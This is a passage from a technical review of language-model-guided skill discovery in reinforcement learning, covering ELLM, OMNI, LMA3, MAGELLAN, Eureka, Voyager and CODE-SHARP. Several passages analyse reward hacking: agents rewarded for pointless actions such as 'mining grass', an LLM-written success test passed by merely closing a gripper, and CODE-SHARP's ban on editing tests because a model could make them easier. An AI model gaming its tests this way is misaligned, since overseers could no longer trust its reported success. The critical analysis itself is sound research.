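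In six simulated environments, with three random seeds and simulated users, the skill-based method reduced safety violations to 2–3% of those of an agent trained on the task reward alone. It earned 92–93% of the task reward of a method that knew the true safety rule. A simpler approach, which fitted one reward to everyone's comparisons and added it to the task reward with equal weights, had 5% of the violations and 82% of the task reward, measured against the same baselines. This approach was sensitive to the weight, and it did worse when one group supplied ten times as many comparisons as the others, because the shared reward then also included that group's own goals. In one navigation environment, however, one of the skill-based method's two versions caused more violations than the simpler approach did.

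HaSD showed a similar benefit on a smaller scale. Hussonnois and colleagues trained controllers to reach random goals in the navigation world without giving them information about the hazards. The controller using HaSD's skills reached 98.5% of goals at an average hazard cost of 6.7, compared with 99.5% and 12.0 for the one using LSD's skills. Removing unwanted behaviour during discovery can therefore make later tasks safer, even when training for those tasks includes no safety information. But it does not guarantee safety, since HaSD's controller still incurred more than half of LSD's hazard cost.

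Lin and Brown's result also depends on the users agreeing. When the researchers reversed some of the comparisons at random, safety violations rose but task performance hardly changed, so the task score alone would not have revealed the problem.

### What a language model saves, and what is lost

A FoG user supplies two short descriptions or one request for a program. DoDont needs videos of a robot that can already do the task, and HaSD and SRSD need hundreds of answers to work well. CLIP can score every second image throughout training, far more images than a person could. It can also recognise postures, such as a twisted body, for which nobody has a formula or a recording.

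Using a language model instead of human feedback saves only a modest amount of time on a single robot. Hussonnois and colleagues spent between 20 minutes and an hour giving feedback, though they were glancing at pictures of paths in a flat world, and judging videos of a humanoid would take longer. FoG's runs last up to a day and take 1.5 times as long as METRA's, so its extra computation can take up to about eight hours. A language model's advantage should grow with the number of robots and behaviours, because each new robot or behaviour needs only another description.

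In exchange, the user gives up the chance to react to what the agent does. Hussonnois and colleagues raised the same objection to LGSD's prompts. If the cheetah finds a harmful movement that does not look like flipping over, FoG's score will not discourage it, but a person comparing or labelling clips could object. People in these studies also judged whole stretches of movement, whereas FoG scores one state at a time. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that FoG may therefore miss whether a process was acceptable, and that the score function is not guaranteed to be appropriate.

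A language model also lacks local information. It has learned what "flipped over" usually means, but not which corner of a particular factory is closed or which risks a particular group of users will not take. Someone still has to write such rules into the description, as the researchers did with the floor colours.

It is still uncertain how these losses compare with the savings, because very few people took part in the experiments with human feedback. Programs with access to the correct answer produced most of the comparisons and labels, and the researchers themselves provided the rest. Yang and colleagues tested FoG against learning from example videos, but not against learning from comparisons or labels made during training.

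## Proposing goals and judging which are worth learning

FoG, HaSD and SRSD evaluate behaviour that the agent has already tried. A language model can also suggest what the agent should try next. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) did this with ELLM (Exploring with Large Language Models), presented in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*. They wanted goals that were varied, sensible (chopping a tree rather than drinking one) and relevant to the agent's current situation (chopping a tree only when one is in view).

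### From a suggestion to a reward

ELLM needs two captioners. One describes the agent's situation, such as the objects in view and the items it carries, and the other describes what the agent does at each step. In Crafter, the language model Codex receives the first description with a list of the available verbs and the question "What do you do?". It then generates a few goals, such as "drink water" and "attack cow".

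An embedding model $E$ turns the caption $c$ of the latest step and the suggested goals $g_1,\dots,g_k$ into vectors. The reward depends on the goal closest to the caption:

$$r=\begin{cases}\max_i \cos\big(E(c),E(g_i)\big) & \text{if this is above a threshold } T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the agent attacks the cow, the caption "attack cow" matches the second goal exactly, so the reward is 1. If it places a stone instead, the reward is probably 0 because neither goal is similar enough to the caption.

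ELLM also drops any suggested goal that the agent has already achieved in the same episode. When Du and colleagues removed this filter, the agent repeated a small set of easy goals, much as Motif's agent fell into loops without its repeat counts.

The policy can receive an embedding of the suggested goals as an extra input or work without one. Only the version with the extra input learns skills that a user can request by name. That version had no significant advantage during exploration, possibly because the policy can usually infer from the situation alone which goals the language model will suggest.

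### Good and bad suggestions in Crafter

Crafter normally has a single "do" action that chops, drinks or attacks depending on what the player is facing. Du and colleagues replaced it with combinations of verbs and nouns, which raised the number of actions from 17 to 260. The agent could now try to drink a furnace or eat a zombie, so common sense had much more to rule out. They then sorted the goals that Codex suggested, and those for which the agent received reward:

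| Kind of goal | Share of suggestions | Share of rewarded goals |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Wrong for the context, such as making a table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Against common sense, such as mining grass | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible in the game, such as making a path | 5.0% | 0% |

Most suggested goals that do not fit the situation go unrewarded because the agent cannot achieve them. For example, it cannot drink water when there is none. Senseless goals can still be rewarded, because ELLM counts a goal as achieved if the agent tries the action in front of the right object. An agent that "mines" grass gets a reward even though nothing happens. As a result, about a third of the rewarded goals were pointless.

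Even so, ELLM's agent unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode, such as collecting wood or placing a table. An agent given perfect suggestions unlocked about nine, and agents that sought novelty unlocked fewer than three. One of the novelty methods rewarded every combination of verb and object once per episode, including senseless ones. It used the same filter against repetition as ELLM but had no language model, so the difference in their results is good evidence that the language model's suggestions helped.

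Some of this help came from the prompt, whose seven examples of good suggestions covered six of the ten sensible actions that earned the agent reward. Du and colleagues therefore tried a prompt with only two examples and more detailed instructions. The share of sensible suggestions fell to 34.1%, but the agent explored about as well as before. The filter may explain this, because it lets a pointless goal earn reward only once per episode, after which the goal stops distracting the agent. However, the new prompt included an instruction to use knowledge of Minecraft, and few environments resemble such a widely discussed game.

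A missing suggestion can do more damage than a bad one. Codex never suggested making a wood pickaxe, which the player needs to mine stone, so the agent had no incentive to learn a step that much of the rest of the game depends on.

### Using the exploration for later tasks

Du and colleagues tested whether this experience helped with seven tasks, including making a wood sword and planting two saplings in a row. Continuing to train the policy learned during exploration on a new task worked poorly for every method, because the agents soon forgot their earlier behaviour. A fresh agent did better when it took half of its random exploratory actions from the old policy. With this approach, ELLM was the only method with some success on all seven tasks, although results varied widely between tasks and training runs. The version that receives goals did best on average, but the researchers gave it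 an advantage by supplying the sequence of subgoals for each task.

They also used Housekeep, a household simulator in which a robot must put misplaced objects where people think they belong. The robot moved using low-level actions such as turning and stepping forward. For each pair of object and place, such as a vase and a kitchen sink, the language model answered yes or no to whether the object belonged there. It correctly identified at least 87% of the wrong places in each of four rooms, but only 50 to 88% of the right ones. Some of its mistakes were reasonable, such as accepting a vase on the living-room table.

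During exploration, ELLM put more objects in the right places than the other methods in three of the four rooms. Its lead was largest in the two rooms where the language model's answers were most accurate. After further training on the correct arrangement, it matched or outperformed them in all four.

These captioners read the simulator's internal state, which a real robot cannot do. Du and colleagues therefore trained a captioner for Crafter on 847 human descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. Performance dropped but remained fairly good. The errors show how much the reward depends on wording. People described chopping grass by its result, collecting a sapling, so the goal "chop grass" never matched the caption for that action. Chopping a tree often also earned the reward for chopping grass.

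ELLM's prompt includes the agent's current situation but not its record of success. The language model may therefore keep suggesting a goal in every episode after the agent has mastered it, or suggest one that is still far too hard. Choosing goals of the right difficulty requires some measure of what the agent can do.

### Learning progress

The usual measure is learning progress, the recent change in an agent's success rate on a task. This is zero for tasks the agent always completes or always fails, so the agent practices tasks where its success rate is changing.

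Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, calculated learning progress in several steps. At regular intervals, they tested the agent on every task and corrected its success rate for luck. If random actions succeed half the time and the agent succeeds 60% of the time, the corrected rate is $(0.6-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0.2$. A moving average of these rates gives a recent estimate, $p_{\text{recent}}$. Averaging that estimate again gives a slower one, $p_{\text{gradual}}$. Learning progress is the gap between them after a rescaling $f$:

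$$LP=\big|f(p_{\text{recent}})-f(p_{\text{gradual}})\big|,\qquad f(p)=\frac{0.9\,p}{p+0.1(1-2p)}.$$

The function $f$ stretches differences between low success rates and compresses those between high ones. Success-rate estimates of 10% and 0% give a learning progress of 0.5, while estimates of 90% and 80% give only about 0.015. The agent therefore practises new skills far more than those it already performs well. Because the formula uses the absolute value, the agent also practises skills whose success rate is falling, which helps it recover skills it is forgetting.

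Learning progress measures whether practice is changing an agent's performance, not whether the skill is worth having. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. Each arrangement is a separate task with its own success rate, so the agent can improve at each one. If the environment allows endless variations, the agent may never stop making progress.

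*Is this machine playing?* (2026) argues that when agents select their own experience, an engineered signal still defines what counts as progress, whether that signal is learning progress, novelty or prediction error. Zhang and colleagues wanted to add a judgement that nobody had managed to express as a formula.

### OMNI's filter for boring tasks

OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness) uses a language model as its model of interestingness, to judge which tasks people would find new and worth learning. Zhang and colleagues argue that language models have learned these notions from human writing, because people tend to write about what interests or bores them.

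OMNI first marks as interesting the task with the agent's highest current success rate. It then gives this task to the language model as one the agent can do, and the model picks out which remaining tasks are boring in comparison. OMNI next marks the unlabelled task with the highest success rate as interesting, and repeats the process until every task has a label. In Crafter, for instance, once "collect wood" is marked as interesting, the model labels collecting two to ten pieces of wood as boring, and the next interesting task might be placing a table.

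Each task's sampling weight, which determines how often the agent practises it, comes from its learning progress. OMNI multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001. Suppose one interesting task has a weight of 0.2 and 90 boring ones have a weight of 0.1 each. Before the change, the interesting task receives

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+90\times 0.1}\approx 2\%$$

of the practice. Afterwards it receives

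$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+90\times 0.0001}\approx 96\%.$$

The agent earns reward only for completing the task it is practising, not for behaviour that the language model judges interesting. A wrong label can still do harm, because the agent will almost never practise a useful task that the model has labelled boring.

### Results in three environments

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the need to survive from Crafter and kept 15 tasks, such as collecting coal and making an iron pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks, which repeated these a given number of times, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. Three groups of agents trained for 100 million steps, with ten random seeds each. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. These are the median results:

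| | Uniform sampling | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Interesting and boring tasks learned, out of 105 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Average success on interesting tasks | 10% | 52% | 78% |

Uniform sampling spent most of its practice on impossible tasks. Learning progress avoided those but spent time on boring, repetitive tasks. OMNI rarely practised the repetitive tasks but still learned the most tasks. Harder tasks in Crafter often require the same material several times, so the agent probably learned many of the repetitive tasks along the way. OMNI also performed best in a shorter test of the original game, which includes monsters and hunger, though this test used only three seeds.

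In the BabyAI grid world, each of 1,364 tasks consisted of one to five instructions, such as going to an object and then opening a door. Agents learned one task with uniform sampling, four with learning progress and eight with OMNI, but average success across all tasks stayed below 1% for every method.

AI2-THOR's simulated kitchen allows an unlimited number of tasks, so GPT-4 proposed new ones from a record of what the agent could and could not yet do, rather than drawing them from a fixed list. For each task, it also wrote the conditions a program would check to decide whether the agent had succeeded. Learning progress determined which tasks from the growing set the agent practised. The agent reached a success rate above 60% on 13 tasks, compared with two when learning progress was used with randomly generated tasks and none with uniform sampling.

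This comparison does not separate the effect of choosing interesting tasks from the effect of choosing easy ones. The random tasks could require up to ten kitchen states in sequence, such as a broken egg and then a potato in the sink, and most were too hard to learn. GPT-4 was prompted to propose tasks that were learnable as well as interesting. In one example from the paper, the agent could already find an apple, a knife and a potato, and one of GPT-4's three proposals was to find the coffee machine. This task is learnable but differs little from what the agent could already do. A fairer baseline would use short random tasks about as hard as GPT-4's.

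Zhang and colleagues also compared OMNI with an oracle, a list of interesting and boring tasks they wrote by hand. The two showed almost no significant difference in the main Crafter experiment and in BabyAI.

### Redundant or uninteresting

The match with the oracle shows that the language model sorted the tasks as the researchers intended, but it is weak evidence of what people find interesting, because no participants rated the tasks. The researchers treated the 15 Crafter tasks as interesting and made the boring tasks by repeating them. In further experiments, they added compound tasks, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe, or synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". The model therefore had to recognise redundant tasks, which is easier than judging whether a new kind of task has any value.

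The prompts made even this easier by including examples. For Crafter, GPT-3 received three worked examples. In one, an agent that could already collect wood had nothing to gain from collecting it again, or from collecting two or three pieces. The BabyAI prompt included examples where recombinations of known tasks were not interesting.

To test how much reasoning each kind of redundancy requires, Zhang and colleagues also replaced GPT-3 with a sentence-embedding model and an algorithm that groups similar vectors. A task counted as boring if it was in the same group as an interesting one. When the only redundant tasks were repeats, this simpler method performed as well as OMNI, so the main result does not depend on a rich notion of interestingness.

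When the pool also contained compound tasks, OMNI did significantly better. A longer sentence such as "collect wood and stone" may have an unusual embedding, even though an agent that can already collect each material has little left to learn from the task. GPT-3 was better at identifying such tasks. In this setting, OMNI learned 11 of the 15 interesting tasks, as many as the oracle, while learning progress alone led to nine.

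For the synonyms, GPT-3 at first did what most people would and labelled "gather wood" as boring for an agent that could already collect wood. This was wrong by the oracle's standard, because the agent received its task as a set of unfamiliar words and had to learn separately that "gather" and "collect" meant the same thing. With GPT-3's original labels, OMNI learned 307 tasks in total, compared with 302 for learning progress and 389 for the oracle. After Zhang and colleagues explained the agent's limitation in the prompt, OMNI learned 393.

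In this experiment, the model improved by departing from how people would ordinarily judge the tasks. Labels scored higher when they helped this agent learn more of the listed tasks, and those labels can differ from ones that match people's interests. A test of interestingness would need tasks that are new and learnable but pointless, such as walking backwards round every tree, and people to say which tasks they would keep.

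The ELLM experiments come somewhat closer to testing whether a language model can judge which goals are worth learning, since Codex had to pick sensible actions from many that were different but senseless. However, rejecting an action such as "drink furnace" mostly requires knowing which verbs go with which nouns, which is much simpler than deciding which of two sensible skills is more worth learning.

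### Comparing the choices of models and people

OMNI and its successor OMNI-EPIC are based on the premise that a language model can stand in for human judgement about what to learn. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly, using results from an earlier experiment in which 175 people played an alchemy game. Players repeatedly chose one of six potions and tried to work out its recipe, which had two or four ingredients. They could choose any potion, earned nothing extra for learning more recipes, and did not know that a test would follow.

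Five language models played a text version 50 times each: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments. People tended to learn the recipes gradually and then cycle through the potions to practise them. GPT-5 and Qwen3 often found one recipe and kept making it. They succeeded more often than people while playing, but did worse on the final test, which covered all six potions.

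Most of the models also spread their choices less evenly than people did, and several favoured whichever potion came first in the list. Gemini behaved most like people, but its runs varied less from one another than people did. Asking the models to reason step by step or to act as human participants made little difference.

These results weaken the general claim that language models have absorbed human interests, but they don't show that OMNI's filter fails. In the game, the model did both the choosing and the learning, and nobody told it to learn as much as possible. OMNI's prompt contains that instruction, a list of what the agent can do and a request to judge each task. The experiment suggests that the instruction matters, since a model left to choose for itself may settle for easy successes. Newer models may behave differently, although Molinaro and colleagues reached the same conclusions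 when GPT-5.4 played the original game on screen.

People and GPT-4o invented different kinds of tasks in *Mind the Gap* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 176 people to make up activities to pass the time in a room with ordinary household objects, and GPT-4o did the same after receiving a profile of each person's values and thinking style. Mental and artistic activities, such as writing and playing music, made up 74% of GPT-4o's tasks. Relaxation and household activities made up only 5%, compared with 32% of people's tasks. GPT-4o also proposed far fewer activities for more than one person than people did.

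Independent raters nevertheless found GPT-4o's tasks more fun and more novel than those of the human participants. A model can therefore propose tasks that people find interesting without proposing the ones they would choose to do. This could matter for a household robot, which would need the physical, everyday activities that GPT-4o neglected. ELLM and OMNI reduce the risk by listing the available actions or tasks in the prompt, which leaves the model less room to propose writing and music instead.

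### Naming what the agent has already done

ELLM can reward only behaviour that its captioner can describe, and only goals that the agent completes in a single step. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) avoids both limits by having a language model read whole episodes. Its agent, LMA3, is autotelic, meaning it sets its own goals. LMA3 acts in CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with 18 pieces of furniture, tools and ingredients. Each episode lasts 25 actions.

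After every episode, ChatGPT reads the record of actions and observations and lists up to ten things the agent achieved, along with the step at which it achieved each one. These need not match the agent's original goal. If the agent set out to fry a potato but only managed to open the fridge, the episode becomes an example of how to open the fridge. ChatGPT then checks, in response to a second prompt, whether the agent really achieved each item.

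For the first 4,000 episodes after its initial random play, LMA3 practises goals from this growing collection. ChatGPT then starts to propose harder goals and splits each into two to four subgoals the agent has already achieved. For example, to serve a fried potato and a roasted apple on a chair, the agent fries the potato, cooks the apple and puts both on the chair.

For each goal, LMA3 simply stores the shortest sequence of actions that achieved it. This works because the kitchen is the same at the start of every episode, but the stored sequence would fail if someone moved the knife. Colas and colleagues chose this simplification to limit the cost of calling ChatGPT, which was about $240 per training run. They were studying how to generate goals, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning flexible skills.

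LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions in 10,000 episodes. Colas and colleagues also wrote 69 test goals, such as slicing each ingredient and opening each container. The agent could achieve a large fraction of them on request. An exact detector that searched the agent's stored sequences found that it had already achieved 98% of them, but ChatGPT had sometimes described something else that happened in the same episode.

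The proposals for new goals increased the variety of goals only slightly, and a version without them also reached 98% after the search. The environment was a kitchen, and most of the proposals were recipes with different ingredients. Variety increased more, and stayed higher, when the researchers replaced 11 simple examples in the describing prompt with more abstract ones written by people, such as finding out whether a key holder has anything on it.

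The figure of 9,000 also overstates how much the agent learned because it counts descriptions, so "pick up the knife" and "wield the knife" are separate entries even if the same actions achieve both. OMNI's filter would probably remove many such goals. In 100 episodes that humans also labeled, ChatGPT accepted 9% of failures and rejected 9% of successes. Because LMA3 keeps the shortest action sequence for each goal, a short sequence that ChatGPT wrongly accepts can replace a longer one that works.

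### Predicting progress on thousands of goals

LMA3 does not track how well it is learning, and Colas and colleagues suggested measuring learning progress as a remedy. But this is difficult with a large collection of goals. OMNI repeatedly tests the agent on every task in its list, which is practical for about a thousand tasks but not for tens of thousands. If progress were estimated from ordinary practice instead, 25,000 goals and 500,000 episodes would give each goal an average of 20 attempts over the whole of training, too few to show when the agent was improving.

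MAGELLAN, a method by Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, predicts the agent's success from the wording of the goal. The agent is itself a small language model, Flan-T5, which learns to act through reinforcement learning. A second copy of this model reads a goal $g$, and a small network turns its internal representation into an estimated probability of success, $C(g)$. Both learn from the outcomes of recent episodes. MAGELLAN also keeps older versions of the estimator, so it can calculate learning progress as

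$$\widehat{LP}(g)=\big|C_{\text{now}}(g)-C_{\text{earlier}}(g)\big|.$$

If the estimate for a goal has risen from 0.2 to 0.5, its learning progress is 0.3, even if the agent has never practised that goal. The estimate can change without practice because goals with similar meanings have similar representations, so when the agent starts to succeed at growing one plant, the estimates for other plants rise too. This worked poorly when the language model's weights were kept fixed.

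Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text world in which the agent grows plants with water, uses plants to raise herbivores and uses herbivores to raise carnivores. Whether a goal is possible depends on what is in the scene. For example, the agent can't raise a lion without water, because it would have no plants with which to raise herbivores. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, 16% required only picking something up and 0.1%, or about 25 goals, involved carnivores.

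Averaged over eight seeds, MAGELLAN was the only method without expert help to reach a success rate of at least 90% in every category. Agents that estimated progress separately for each goal never mastered the carnivore category. On goals the agent had not practised, MAGELLAN's predictions of success were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for the separate estimates, which start at zero for every new goal.

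A baseline with expert help learned faster still. Experts had sorted its achievable goals into the four categories and put the impossible ones in a fifth group. When this agent explored, it first picked a group at random, so only about one in five exploratory attempts went to an impossible goal. MAGELLAN explored by picking goals at random, so about four in five of its exploratory attempts went to impossible goals. Knowing in advance which goals are impossible is a large advantage, and nobody would have that information in an open-ended environment.

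Gaven and colleagues also replaced all the goals partway through training. If the agent was making progress on some category of goals then, MAGELLAN identified new goals of the same kind and continued with them, performing about as well as the baseline with expert groups. When the agent was making no progress on any category, MAGELLAN had nothing to generalise from, and the expert groups helped the agent find new learnable goals sooner. The researchers advise against applying their findings to real-world open-ended learning, because they used only small language models and a tightly controlled world.

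Better estimates of learning progress do not solve the problem that OMNI addresses. In Crafter, agents using only learning progress had direct measurements for every task, but the repeated tasks still distracted them. MAGELLAN also chooses among goals that people have supplied, so it could complement a language model that invents goals, as LMA3's does. *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL* proposes such a combination. A language model uses estimates of difficulty and learnability to write each goal as code for a reward function, and the agent then uses learning progress to select which goals to practise.

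## Writing skills as programs that build on one another

ELLM rewards an agent when a caption resembles a suggested goal, so the reward depends on the caption's wording. A program can instead check directly whether the agent has reached the goal. In Crafter, for example, one line of code can test whether the player has a stone pickaxe. A program can also list the skills that must come first, such as mining stone, so that new skills build on old ones.

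### Rewards for a task that someone has chosen

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots. GPT-4 received a short description of the task and the code that defines the environment's variables. It wrote 16 reward functions, and a separate agent trained on each. A fitness function measured how well each trained agent did the task. GPT-4 then received the reward function whose agent scored highest, with a record of how the value of each term had changed during training. It wrote 16 revisions, in which it could adjust a constant, rewrite a term or add a new one. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per environment, each lasting five rounds.

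In tests on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards matched or outperformed those written by experts on 24 tasks, or 83%. A simulated hand also learned to spin a pen between its fingers through a curriculum that built up to the full task.

In Eureka, a person chooses each task and supplies the fitness function, so Eureka does not discover skills. On many of the tasks, this function only registers success or failure. It can rank trained agents, but an agent that never succeeds by chance would learn nothing from it.

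### A library of code

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 to choose the tasks as well. Its agent plays Minecraft, and the prompt gives GPT-4 the goal of discovering as many diverse things as possible, along with a list of what the agent is carrying, what is nearby, and which earlier tasks succeeded or failed. GPT-4 proposes a task and writes a program to carry it out. If the program fails, GPT-4 uses the error messages to revise it, for up to four rounds. A separate call to GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete.

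Voyager stores successful programs in a skill library. For each new task, it uses an embedding search to find the five most relevant programs and adds them to the prompt, so that new programs can call old ones. Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. In a new world, it made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts, after 19 rounds on average. Without the library, it succeeded in two of three attempts, after 36 rounds.

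Voyager's programs call Mineflayer, a set of ready-made Minecraft controls that handles the movements, so Voyager does not train a policy. *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) puts Mineflayer at 13,000 lines of code. Few other environments have anything like it, so in most of them an agent has to learn the movements itself.

### When one model sets the task and writes the test

*Agentic Skill Discovery* (Zhao, Weber and Wermter, 2024) combined task proposals with Eureka-style rewards. A simulated robot arm stood at a table with two cubes, a plate and a drawer. GPT-3.5 proposed tasks such as "pick up cube A", and its prompt listed the tasks the robot had already completed or failed.

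Nobody had written a fitness function for these tasks, so the language model also had to write the test for success. In each run, it wrote three tests per task and three reward functions for each test, then refined the reward functions over three generations. Each task took about six hours on six graphics processors.

Zhao and colleagues describe the model in this arrangement as both player and referee. One of its tests for picking up cube A checked only whether the gripper was nearly closed, which a robot can achieve without holding the cube. A better version also checked the cube's height. When a test is faulty, the search favours rewards that teach the wrong behaviour, and the useless result enters the library as a skill.

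Zhao and colleagues therefore added a second check by GPT-4V, an image-and-text model that compared the start and end of each recorded attempt. They also inspected the policies. Their counts for 23 tasks add up to about 300 policies that passed the coded tests, but fewer than 40% of these did the task. GPT-4V accepted 116 of the policies that passed, and 102 of those (88%) were valid.

The second check helped, but more than half of the 102 valid policies came from two tasks that only required moving the arm to a given position. GPT-4V was less reliable on harder tasks. It accepted four policies for stacking one cube on the other, none of which worked, and rejected seven good policies for moving the arm over a cube.

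The robot learned 17 of the 24 proposed tasks. One of the failures was closing the drawer, which was already closed at the start of every episode. The robot learned to stack the cubes once the language model split the task into picking up one cube and placing it on the other. Training for the second part began where the first part ended.

### A success test and its prerequisites

CODE-SHARP, the system of Bornemann and colleagues, makes such dependencies part of every skill. A language model writes each skill $\sigma$ as a Python program that contains a success test, such as whether the player has a stone pickaxe, and an ordered list of pairs $(c_i,u_i)$. Each $c_i$ is a condition that must hold before the agent attempts the skill, and $u_i$ is a skill from the archive that can make $c_i$ true.

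The program uses this list to decide what the agent should work on. If the target is $\sigma$ and the current state is $s$, the active skill is

$$T(\sigma,s)=\begin{cases}T(u_i,s) & \text{if } c_i \text{ is the first condition of } \sigma \text{ that fails in } s,\\ \sigma & \text{if every condition of } \sigma \text{ holds in } s.\end{cases}$$

The program checks the target's conditions in order. At the first one that fails, it switches to the skill paired with that condition and checks that skill's conditions in the same way. It stops when it reaches a skill whose conditions all hold. The links between skills never form a loop, so the search always ends.

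Suppose the target is a stone pickaxe, and the agent is standing beside a tree with one piece of wood and nothing else. With the skills from one of Bornemann and colleagues' archives, the search runs as follows:

| Skill | Conditions, in order | First to fail | Next skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craft stone pickaxe | Has wood; has stone; is near a crafting table | Has stone | Mine stone |
| Mine stone | Has a pickaxe; is near stone | Has a pickaxe | Craft wood pickaxe |
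| Craft wood pickaxe | Has wood; is near a crafting table | Is near a crafting table | Place crafting table |
| Place crafting table | Has two pieces of wood | Has two pieces of wood | Mine wood |
| Mine wood | Is near a tree | None | None: this skill is active |

The agent therefore mines wood. The program repeats the search at every time step, so once the agent has two pieces of wood, placing the table becomes the active skill. Placing the table uses up wood, and if none is left, the first condition for the stone pickaxe fails and the program sends the agent back to mining wood. The program needs no special rule for this case because it always starts the search again from the current state.

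One policy carries out all the skills. It receives the state and an embedding of the active skill's name, which plays the same role as the code $z$ in DIAYN. The agent earns a reward each time it passes the active skill's success test, so it also earns rewards before it reaches the target.

The language model runs only between stretches of training, when it adds skills to the archive or revises them. The conditions and success tests are ordinary code, which is fast enough to run at each of the 100 million training steps in the Craftax-Classic experiment.

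### Why only the last step is new

When "craft stone pickaxe" becomes the active skill, the agent already has wood and stone and is near a table, so it only has to learn to choose the crafting action. It learned the earlier steps as separate skills, and the policy still receives each skill's name when that skill is active.

A rough calculation shows how much it can help to reuse learned skills. Suppose a task has five steps, and an untrained agent has a 10% chance of getting each one right. It completes all five in $0.1^5$ of its attempts, or one in 100,000, so it would almost never receive a reward for the whole task. If the agent has already learned the first four steps and gets each right 90% of the time, it reaches the last step in $0.9^4\approx 66\%$ of attempts. With the same 10% chance on that step, it completes the task in about one attempt in 15.

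The language model's work is also easier, because it has to specify only the immediate prerequisites of each new skill. The program for mining stone refers to a pickaxe but not to the table or the wood needed to make one. But an unreliable skill near the bottom of the archive limits every skill that depends on it. If the agent completed each of those four earlier steps only half the time, it would reach the last one in about 6% of attempts.

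Bornemann and colleagues divide the reward for each skill by its success rate, up to a maximum reward of 10, to give difficult skills enough practice. A skill that succeeds half the time has a reward of about 2, and one that succeeds 5% of the time has a reward of 10. Choosing difficult targets more often would not have the same effect, because the agent would then also spend more time on their prerequisites.

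The other adjustment favours skills whose conditions already hold but are usually hard to meet. The program applies it when picking a new target, after the agent reaches its current one or goes 200 steps without progress. If the agent succeeds at mining iron only 5% of the time but has some now, a skill that requires iron gets a weight of about $1/0.05=20$, so the agent can practise that skill before it loses the iron.

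### Proposing, testing and repairing skills

CODE-SHARP adds skills to the archive in rounds. In each round, the language model receives the environment's source code, the current archive and a list of failed proposals, and proposes ten skills. To keep the proposals varied, the program draws a category for each one from a fixed list. The model then turns the proposals into Python code.

In a separate call, the language model judges the ten and selects at most two. It checks that the code is correct, that the agent could learn the skill with its current abilities, and that the skill is new.

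A copy of the agent then trains on the archive with the candidates added, and the program measures the success rate on each candidate at the beginning and end of this trial run. A candidate enters the archive only if its success rate rises by at least 5 percentage points.

The trial measures learning progress, which OMNI uses to decide what to practise and CODE-SHARP uses to decide what to keep. The trial rejected 7% of the judge's selections in Craftax-Classic, 12% in the grid world XLand-MiniGrid and 19% in AI2-THOR. The judge was therefore usually right about what the agent could learn, but not reliable enough to replace the trial.

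The language model also revises weak skills, which Bornemann and colleagues call mutation. The program picks a skill with probability proportional to $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is its success rate, so a skill that succeeds 20% of the time is eight times as likely to be picked as one that succeeds 90% of the time. The model then writes five variants of the skill. It may add, remove or reorder conditions, change a threshold or choose a different prerequisite, but it may not change the success test, because it could then raise the success rate by making the test easier.

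Testing a variant requires no further training because the policy receives only the name of the active skill, and a variant changes only the order in which the program activates skills the agent has already practised. The method runs the agent with each variant and keeps the best one if its success rate is higher than the original's. For instance, one skill for killing an orc sent the agent down into the dungeon before it had made a stone sword, and the improved version had it make the sword first.

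The language model chooses the skills, but people wrote the list of categories and decided which kinds of revision the model may try. They also set the rough size of a skill through the prompts, which rule out skills that consist of a single basic action and skills so broad that their success test needs the word "any".

### Results in three environments

Bornemann and colleagues compared CODE-SHARP with OMNI and ELLM, which also choose their own goals and train an agent from scratch. They scored each agent on a list of achievements that people had defined. To test an achievement, they had the CODE-SHARP or OMNI agent run the discovered skill whose name was closest to it in meaning, while ELLM's agent received the name of the achievement. These are the median success rates across achievements, with the means in brackets:

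| | CODE-SHARP | OMNI | ELLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax-Classic, 22 achievements | 94.8% (67.2%) | 15.8% (39.2%) | 8.1% (39.8%) |
| XLand-MiniGrid, 20 achievements | 79.2% (61.6%) | 2.2% (19.3%) | 29.7% (45.4%) |
| AI2-THOR, 98 achievements | 66.7% (56.1%) | 0% (20.1%) | 0% (22.0%) |

Craftax-Classic is the version of Craftax without the dungeon levels. The paper's headline result is that CODE-SHARP outperformed earlier methods sixfold there, but that figure compares only medians. Its mean success rate was about 1.7 times that of either OMNI or ELLM. The median of 22 achievements lies between the 11th and 12th best. CODE-SHARP's agent succeeded at least 94% of the time on exactly 12 achievements, so its median falls just within those high scores. OMNI's agent succeeded more than half the time on ten achievements, so its median falls just below those ten scores. CODE-SHARP's agent succeeded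 more than half the time on 15 achievements, and ELLM's did so on 9.

CODE-SHARP's lead comes from tasks that require long sequences of steps. Its agent made iron pickaxes and iron swords about 95% of the time and found diamonds 16% of the time, while the ELLM and OMNI agents never did any of these. CODE-SHARP's agent did worse on several shorter tasks. It defeated a zombie in 14% of attempts, compared with 97% for ELLM and 86% for OMNI, and it never achieved "wake up", which ELLM's agent managed 85% of the time.

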